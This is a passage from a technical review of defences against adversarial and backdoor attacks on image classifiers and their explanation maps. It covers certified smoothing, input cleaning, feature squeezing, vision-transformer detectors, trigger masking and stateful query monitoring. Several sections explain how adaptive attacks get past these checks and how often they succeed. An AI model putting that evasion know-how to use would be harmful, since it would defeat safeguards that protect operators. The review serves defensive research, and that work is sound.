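| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 | none |
| High learning rate | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 | none |
| Penalty on the input gradient | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 | about 4 times the time |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 | an extra forward and backward pass |
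| Smooth activations from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 | none |
| Smooth activations swapped in afterwards | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 | none |

A high learning rate gives nearly the best accuracy and stability without extra computation, though the scores vary a lot between pictures. High stability scores can be misleading, as the last row shows. Replacing ResNet-50's ReLUs with smooth curves after training made its maps perfectly stable but reduced its accuracy to 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes. An operator could use the original network for the answers and the smoothed copy only for the maps, but the maps would then explain the copy, whose answers are no better than guesses.

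Three of the methods in the table also improved both stability and accuracy on ResNet-50, so making maps stable doesn't have to reduce accuracy. However, these models were trained from scratch on a small dataset, which may explain the gain in accuracy. Mehrpanah and colleagues leave tests on the full ImageNet and on pretrained transformers to later work.

### Why the gain often fails for attention maps

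Another kind of map is made from a vision transformer's attention weights, which control how image patches share information. Mehrpanah and colleagues show that a high learning rate often doesn't make these maps more stable and can make them less so.

The reason is softmax, which turns raw scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The entropy of these weights measures how evenly they spread attention over the patches. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that the lower the entropy a layer can reach, the further an attack could move its attention weights.

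For example, suppose the layer assigns weights to two patches. If the weights can't be more uneven than 0.6 and 0.4, an attack can move them by a distance of at most 0.28, by swapping them. If they can reach 0.99 and 0.01, a swap moves them by 1.39.

An earlier theorem by other researchers shows that the lowest entropy an attention map can reach falls roughly exponentially as a layer's weight matrices grow, and Mehrpanah and colleagues observed that these matrices grow with the learning rate. So the high learning rate that makes gradient maps more stable also allows attention maps to change more. The proof concerns how far attention maps could move in the worst case, so it doesn't establish that every model trained this way is fragile. But in experiments with 500 pictures at each learning rate, attention maps further from uniform were more sensitive.

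Making attention maps more stable can make them less useful. The most stable map gives every patch the same weight, so it doesn't show which patches mattered. People find sharp maps more useful, but an attack can also change those maps the most.

To check that softmax was responsible, Mehrpanah and colleagues replaced softmax attention with a form whose weights don't have to add up to 1. A high learning rate then made attention maps more stable too when the model used GELU, a smooth activation function. They offer this as a test of their explanation rather than a finished defence. The result depends heavily on the activation function, and replacing softmax makes existing pretrained weights unusable. Very high learning rates can also make attention collapse during training.

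### What a certificate guarantees

All the defences so far rest on attacks that somebody has tried. A certificate is a proof that no attack within a given distance can succeed, including attacks not yet invented. *Improving Interpretation Faithfulness for Vision Transformers* (Hu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) presents a certificate that covers a transformer's answer and its attention map together.

The method builds on randomised smoothing. The system adds random noise to the picture, removes it with a diffusion model (a network trained to clean noisy images) and passes the result to the transformer. It repeats this many times with fresh noise and bases its answer on all the results.

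This gives a guarantee because the attacker's small change gets lost in the noise. Imagine two clouds of noisy copies, one around the original photograph and one around the altered one. If the attacker's change is small compared with the noise, the clouds overlap almost completely, and the system sees nearly the same mixture of pictures in both cases. A standard measure of the difference between two such clouds, the Rényi divergence, is

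$$D_\alpha = \frac{\alpha R^2}{2\sigma^2}$$

where $R$ is the distance between the photographs, $\sigma$ is the strength of the noise, and $\alpha > 1$ is a setting of the measure. Whatever the system computes from the noisy copies can't increase this difference. If it is small enough compared with the lead of the top class, the answer can't change.

For a picture that meets the conditions, the certificate guarantees that every altered version within distance $R$ gets the same class and that at least a share $\beta$ of the $k$ most important patches stays the same. With $k = 10$ and $\beta = 0.8$, at least eight of the top ten patches would remain in the top ten after any such attack.

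A certificate does not show that the class is correct or that the top patches are the right ones. A watermark can be among the top patches of every certified map. Nor does a certificate show that a picture is free of tampering. If the system certifies a photograph as "goldfish" within distance $R$, nobody produced that answer by changing a "dog" photograph by less than $R$. But an attacker who made a larger change could have moved the picture far enough past the class boundary for the system to certify it as "goldfish".

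The size of $R$ therefore matters a great deal, and here it seems to be tiny. Take a picture for which the system answers "dog" on 99% of noisy copies and one other class on the rest. By the formulas of Hu and colleagues, $R$ can then be at most about $1.9\sigma$. Their default noise is 8 brightness steps, which gives a distance of about 15 steps. An attacker could use all of that on a single colour value. Spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 photograph, it comes to

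$$\frac{15}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.04$$

of a brightness step per value, less than an image file can record. ADV2's budget is 8 steps per value, about 200 times as much. More noise would extend the guarantee, but it would also destroy more of the picture.

Hu and colleagues also tried attacks just outside the certified distance. On ImageNet, they fooled the classifier 23% of the time at $1.5R$ and 64% of the time at $2R$. They take this as a sign that the proof doesn't understate the real protection by much. For an operator, it also means that protection falls off quickly beyond the certified distance.

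The defence did better in their other tests, where a standard ViT reached 85% accuracy under attacks of 8 steps per value, but accuracy under the same attacks was 78% to 82% without the defence. With the same budget, AdViT fooled every undefended transformer on every photograph in its tests. The attacks in the defence's tests must have been much weaker, so the 85% is little evidence of how well the defence would work against a capable attacker.

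The other obstacle is computation time. Removing the noise from one copy takes about 0.32 seconds, which Hu and colleagues describe as quite fast. But they suggest repeating the process as many as 100,000 times, which would take almost nine hours for a single picture, although processing many copies in parallel would shorten the wait. Using fewer copies would take less time but would give a less certain estimate of how often each class wins, and so a smaller certified distance.

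Other certificates cover changes to the model as well as its inputs. Baniecki and Biecek describe a method that can prove that, within a given set of inputs or model weights, no explanation misleads in the way an attacker intends. It was tested on tables of personal data and small images, such as handwritten digits and miniature medical scans. Protection against altered weights could matter to a buyer worried about slight tampering after training. It does not help if the supplier trained the model to mislead from the start, because the certificate would then describe the stability of misleading explanations.

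## Checking and cleaning inputs before they are classified

Retraining a classifier takes time, and the certificate in the last section may need thousands of noisy copies of every picture. An operator can instead leave the classifier unchanged and add a step before it that takes less computation. One version removes fine detail that might belong to an attack, then classifies the cleaned picture. Another classifies the picture both before and after cleaning and rejects it if the two classifications differ too much.

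Both versions rely on the assumption that slightly altering a photograph will disrupt an attack without making the object unrecognisable. For example, slight blurring leaves a dog recognisable but may destroy the exact pattern of small changes that makes the classifier label it a goldfish.

When cleaning works, the system labels the image correctly and nobody learns of the attack. *From Pixels to Trajectory* (2025) argues that cleaning therefore can't identify or deter attackers. Rejecting images whose label changes when they are blurred raises an alarm, but this also happens with some legitimate photographs, and staff have to deal with those false alarms too.

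### Ways to remove fine changes

Bit-depth reduction rounds each colour value to one of a few levels. An ordinary image file has 256 levels per colour, while 3 bits allow only 8, spaced about 36 of the original steps apart. Most of these attacks change a value by at most 8 steps. If colour values are evenly spread, rounding cancels an 8-step change about 78% of the time and enlarges it to about 36 steps the other 22%.

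Median smoothing replaces each pixel with the middle value of its neighbourhood, for instance a 3-by-3 square. An attack that brightens a single pixel in a picture of a lawn hardly changes the middle value, but one that brightens all nine pixels equally raises it by the same amount, so the change survives. Non-local smoothing averages patches that look alike, even when they are some distance apart.

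JPEG compression divides the picture into small blocks, represents each block as a mixture of coarse and fine patterns, and stores the fine ones less precisely. Random resizing and padding changes the picture's size slightly and places it at a random position on a blank background. This removes little detail, but the attacker can't predict where each pixel will land.

### Feature squeezing against ADV2

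Feature squeezing is a widely used check of the rejecting kind. *Provable Adversarial Detection* (2026), which uses it as a baseline, gives the score as

$$s(x) = \lVert p(x) - p(x')\rVert_1$$

where $p(x)$ lists the class probabilities for the picture and $p(x')$ those for its transformed version. The score runs from 0 to 2. Suppose the classifier gives an attacked photograph 0.95 for "goldfish" and 0.03 for "dog", and smoothing changes these to 0.20 and 0.75. The two differences alone add up to 1.47, so almost any threshold would catch the attack.

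Zhang and colleagues tested four transformations on ResNet-50. The table gives the share of attacked inputs each detected. "Adaptive" means the attacker's objective included the check.

| Transformation | Ordinary PGD | ADV2, MASK | ADV2, RTS | Adaptive ADV2, MASK | Adaptive ADV2, RTS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 bits per colour | 92.3% | 84.1% | 94.0% | 11.7% | 29.4% |
| 3 bits per colour | 72.7% | 89.2% | 88.3% | 35.9% | 13.9% |
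| 3×3 smoothing | 97.3% | 98.6% | 99.0% | 16.5% | 3.4% |
| Non-local smoothing | 52.3% | 74.7% | 75.3% | 51.7% | 29.4% |

When the attacker doesn't expect it, the check works well and detects basic ADV2 more often than PGD in seven of the eight comparisons. It doesn't use the attribution map, so a normal-looking map doesn't help the attacker evade it. This makes it a useful complement to a human reviewer, who may miss inputs with normal-looking maps.

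Against the adaptive attack, 3×3 smoothing went from the best of the four transformations to one of the worst. The maps' overlap with the originals barely changed, with mean IoU falling from 0.65 to 0.61 for MASK and rising from 0.93 to 0.94 for RTS.

These averages give a rough joint success rate if we assume that the classifier got every adaptive input wrong and that the averages cover the same inputs as the smoothing test. For RTS, a mean IoU of 0.94 implies that at least 88% of the maps scored above 0.5. The check caught 3.4% of the inputs, so at least 84% fooled the classifier, kept a plausible map and passed the check. For MASK, the same calculation gives a minimum of only about 5%.

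Zhang and colleagues don't report a misclassification rate for the adaptive attack or a false alarm rate for the check. They also don't report whether a single altered picture can pass all four transformations, which might be much harder than passing one.

The missing false alarm rate matters because estimates differ widely. *A Survey of Adversarial Defenses in Vision-based Systems* (2025) reports that feature squeezing raises few false alarms, whereas *Provable Adversarial Detection* sets the threshold to give a false alarm rate of 20%. When the large majority of inputs are legitimate, nearly every alarm at that setting would be false.

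### Why smoothing stopped AdvEdge but not QuScore

Simple cleaning had very different effects on two attacks from the same research group. On ImageNet-style photographs, Abdukhamidov and colleagues found that median smoothing cut AdvEdge's success from at least 94% to 35.2% under PGD, 23.8% under C&W and 14.4% under StAdv. Bit-depth reduction had a similar effect. Both worked better than adversarial training in the same experiment.

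QuScore, the black-box attack that starts from AdvEdge pictures and refines them using the target's scores, kept most of its success. Abdukhamidov and colleagues tested it on ImageNet against two targets. The ranges below cover two surrogates and two interpreters.

| Transformation | Success, VGG-19 | Success, Inception-V3 | Mean queries, VGG-19 | Mean queries, Inception-V3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
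| None | 100% | 95% | 158–180 | 363–480 |
| Random resizing and padding | 92–95% | 82–87% | 77–152 | 101–249 |
| Bit-depth reduction | 99–100% | 96% | 114–168 | 442–515 |
| Median smoothing | 100% | 96–97% | 90–118 | 248–315 |
| JPEG compression | 95–99% | 81–86% | 133–164 | 324–455 |

An obvious explanation is that QuScore gets feedback from the defended system, submitting images until one is misclassified after cleaning. AdvEdge's objective has no term for the filter.

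But feedback can't explain everything, because QuScore's median stayed at 5 queries under all four transformations. At least half of its successes came from the five prepared pictures, before any search. Under median smoothing, those successes made up at least 48% of all attempts, against a network the attacker had not optimised for. AdvEdge's success rate was 35.2% at best, with full knowledge of the classifier. Having five pictures to try instead of one presumably helps, but the two attacks also have different goals.

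AdvEdge aims for one wrong class chosen at random, while QuScore accepts any wrong class. Suppose an attack makes the classifier label a dog as "goldfish", and smoothing changes the label to a similar but incorrect dog breed. QuScore has still succeeded. AdvEdge has failed if only the chosen class counts as success, but the paper's loose definition leaves some doubt about whether it does.

QuScore counts any wrong class as a success, so errors caused by the filter can also raise its success rate. Median smoothing made the attack slightly more successful against Inception-V3 and reduced the mean number of queries by 30% to 43% across both targets. The smoothing probably made the classifiers less accurate, and some photographs may have been misclassified even without an attack. The paper does not report accuracy on photographs that were smoothed but not attacked, so readers cannot subtract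 these errors from QuScore's success rate.

Random resizing raises a similar problem. If a picture gets a wrong label on 10% of random placements, submitting it five times has a 41% chance of producing at least one wrong label. The search stops at the first wrong label, even though the same picture would usually get the right label next time. The paper doesn't mention resubmitting successful pictures.

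The two experiments also used different photographs and possibly filters of different strengths. A fair comparison would run both attacks on the same photographs with the same filter, once with feedback and once without. It would also count the unaltered photographs that are misclassified only after filtering.

AdvEdge's low rates apply to an attacker who ignores the filter. *DRIFT* (2025) tested attacks that take the transformation into account but target only the classification. With JPEG compression or BaRT, a defence based on random transformations, accuracy under attack fell close to zero on all four classifiers tested. The paper's own defence, also called DRIFT, kept about 60% accuracy on one of the classifiers.

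### Detecting attacks on vision transformers

*ViTGuard* (Sun, Nwodo and colleagues, 2024) examines the classifier's internal processing, whereas feature squeezing compares only its final probabilities. ViTGuard hides half of the picture's patches at random, and a second network, trained only on clean pictures, fills them in from the visible half. This replaces part of whatever the attacker added. The classifier then processes both the submitted picture and the reconstruction, and two detectors compare the results.

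One detector compares the model's attention to each patch. The other compares the classification token, an internal summary of the picture that the model uses to compute its class scores. If either distance exceeds a threshold, the system rejects the picture.

The table gives results for a ViT-Base model on Tiny-ImageNet, a collection of small pictures in 200 classes. The measure is the probability that a randomly chosen attacked picture scores as more suspicious than a randomly chosen clean one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

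| Attack | Feature squeezing | Attention detector | Token detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 0.62 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| C&W | 0.86 | 0.94 | 0.99 |
| Transfer from a convolutional network | 0.66 | 0.91 | 0.96 |
| Four patches changed without limit | 0.82 | 0.99 | 0.78 |

The extra computation is modest, at 2.4 milliseconds per picture for the reconstruction, compared with 0.2 for the classifier.

Sun and colleagues also tested an attacker who knows the whole defence and includes both distances in the objective. Without the detectors, this attack succeeded 55.8% of the time on CIFAR-100 and 42.4% on Tiny-ImageNet. With both detectors set to a 1% false alarm rate, its success rates fell to 24.3% and 11.6%, and at 5% they fell to 6.7% and 5.6%.

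Sun and colleagues conclude that the adaptive attack failed, but this is too favourable to the defence at the 1% setting, where the attack succeeded 24% of the time. An attacker who can choose among several photographs would do fairly well at that rate. The attack may also have been weak, because ordinary C&W fooled the undefended classifier almost every time and this version only about half the time. Evading the detectors may make it harder to change the class, or the attack may have needed better tuning. The random masking makes tuning harder, though attackers have beaten other random defences by averaging over many random draws.

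None of the attacks in these tests was designed to keep the explanation normal, and a dual attack might have an advantage against the attention detector. Suppose a dual attack makes the model classify a dog as a goldfish while its attention stays on the dog. The reconstruction removes part of the attack, so the model may now classify the image as a dog, with its attention still on the dog. The two attention patterns would then match, and the detector would find little difference. The token should still differ because the classifications do, so the token detector looks like the better choice against dual attacks. It also worked better on CaiT, another transformer, where it scored 0.90 to 1.00 and the attention detector scored only 0.69 to 0.79.

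*Protego* (2025) presents another detector for vision transformers. It argues that earlier detection methods have trouble with adaptive attacks and reports that its own method withstands them.

### Covering a suspected trigger

If the attribution map highlights a backdoor's trigger, the system can cover that spot and classify the picture again. Subramanya, Saha and colleagues (2022), in *Backdoor Attacks on Vision Transformers*, tested this by placing a black square over the most highlighted point. The trigger was a 30-by-30-pixel patch, just under 2% of the picture.

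The attacker in this test supplies only training pictures, all correctly labelled and with no visible trigger.

| Model | Attack success before / after covering | Accuracy on clean pictures before / after |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (convolutional) | 55.0% / 49.0% | 71.6% / 59.0% |
| ResNet50 (convolutional) | 34.8% / 37.2% | 73.9% / 63.5% |
| ViT-Base (transformer) | 61.4% / 16.4% | 79.0% / 76.9% |
| PatchConv (transformer) | 38.4% / 14.4% | 80.3% / 76.0% |
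| CaiT (transformer) | 83.9% / 31.0% | 85.3% / 74.2% |

Covering the area that the map highlights helped the transformers a lot but barely helped the convolutional networks, because the convolutional networks' maps mostly missed the trigger. Maps can therefore miss a backdoor that the attacker has done nothing to hide from them, at least when the trigger is never visible in the training images.

The square lowers accuracy on clean pictures because it covers part of the object. Subramanya and colleagues reduced this loss for ViT-Base by also covering highlighted regions during training. Attack success fell to 12.6%, and accuracy on the attacked class with the square in place rose from 73.2% to 76.4%.

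The method requires a rough estimate of the trigger's size. A trigger that changes the whole picture, such as a photo filter, leaves no spot to cover. The method also relies on the map to place the black square, so with a "full disguise" backdoor the square would cover the dog and leave the trigger visible.

### Limiting repeated queries

Many black-box attacks submit hundreds or thousands of slightly different versions of one picture. A service can store a compact fingerprint of every query and compare each new query with the stored fingerprints. If the new query is too similar to an earlier one, the service rejects it or bans the account. *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks* (2019) was an early proposal of this kind. Attackers can open many accounts, so later systems such as Blacklight keep one store for all users.

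*Stateful Defenses for Machine Learning Models Are Not Yet Secure* (Feng, Fawaz and colleagues, 2023) found that attackers who adapt to the monitoring can raise their success rate from almost 0% to almost 100%. A stricter similarity rule would catch more attackers, but it could also flag honest users who send similar pictures, such as successive frames from a security camera. *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues, 2023) analyses this trade-off and derives upper limits on detection for a general class of fingerprints.

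In *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality*, Lee, Fang and Chang (2026) try to ease the trade-off with a second test. Once the system has found a series of similar queries, it checks whether the probability of the original class depends on earlier values in the series. This probability tends to drift in an attack because each query builds on the last, but they expect it to vary without a pattern in camera frames.

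In one test, the system flagged all 100 attack sequences and none of 300 harmless ones, including camera frames and noisy copies of a picture. On ImageNet, Blacklight with its default settings also caught all 100 attacks but flagged 190 of the harmless sequences. After tuning, it flagged no harmless sequences but caught only 41 attacks.

Lee and colleagues also tried two attacks strengthened with Feng and colleagues' method, and neither succeeded within 50,000 queries. With 20 images per dataset, the true success rate could still be as high as 14%. Lee and colleagues' versions of the attacks may also have been weaker than the originals, because they succeeded only 35% and 55% of the time against Blacklight on ImageNet, while Feng and colleagues had reported nearly 100%.

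The new system needs at least 15 similar queries before it applies the second test, and it identified attacks after an average of 20 queries on CIFAR-10 and 45 on ImageNet. At least half of QuScore's successful attacks need only five queries, so monitoring could prevent at most about half of them, mainly those that depend on a long search. It would also miss SingleADV, whose queries are unrelated photographs.

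A service can also alter the probabilities it returns to mislead the attacker's search. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) shows that adaptive attacks can bypass earlier defences of this type. *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion* (2026) reports that a newer one withstood two adaptive attacks. But altering the probabilities, like withholding them, would not affect QuScore's first five queries, which is a reason to combine monitoring with defences against transfer, as the 2019 proposal did.
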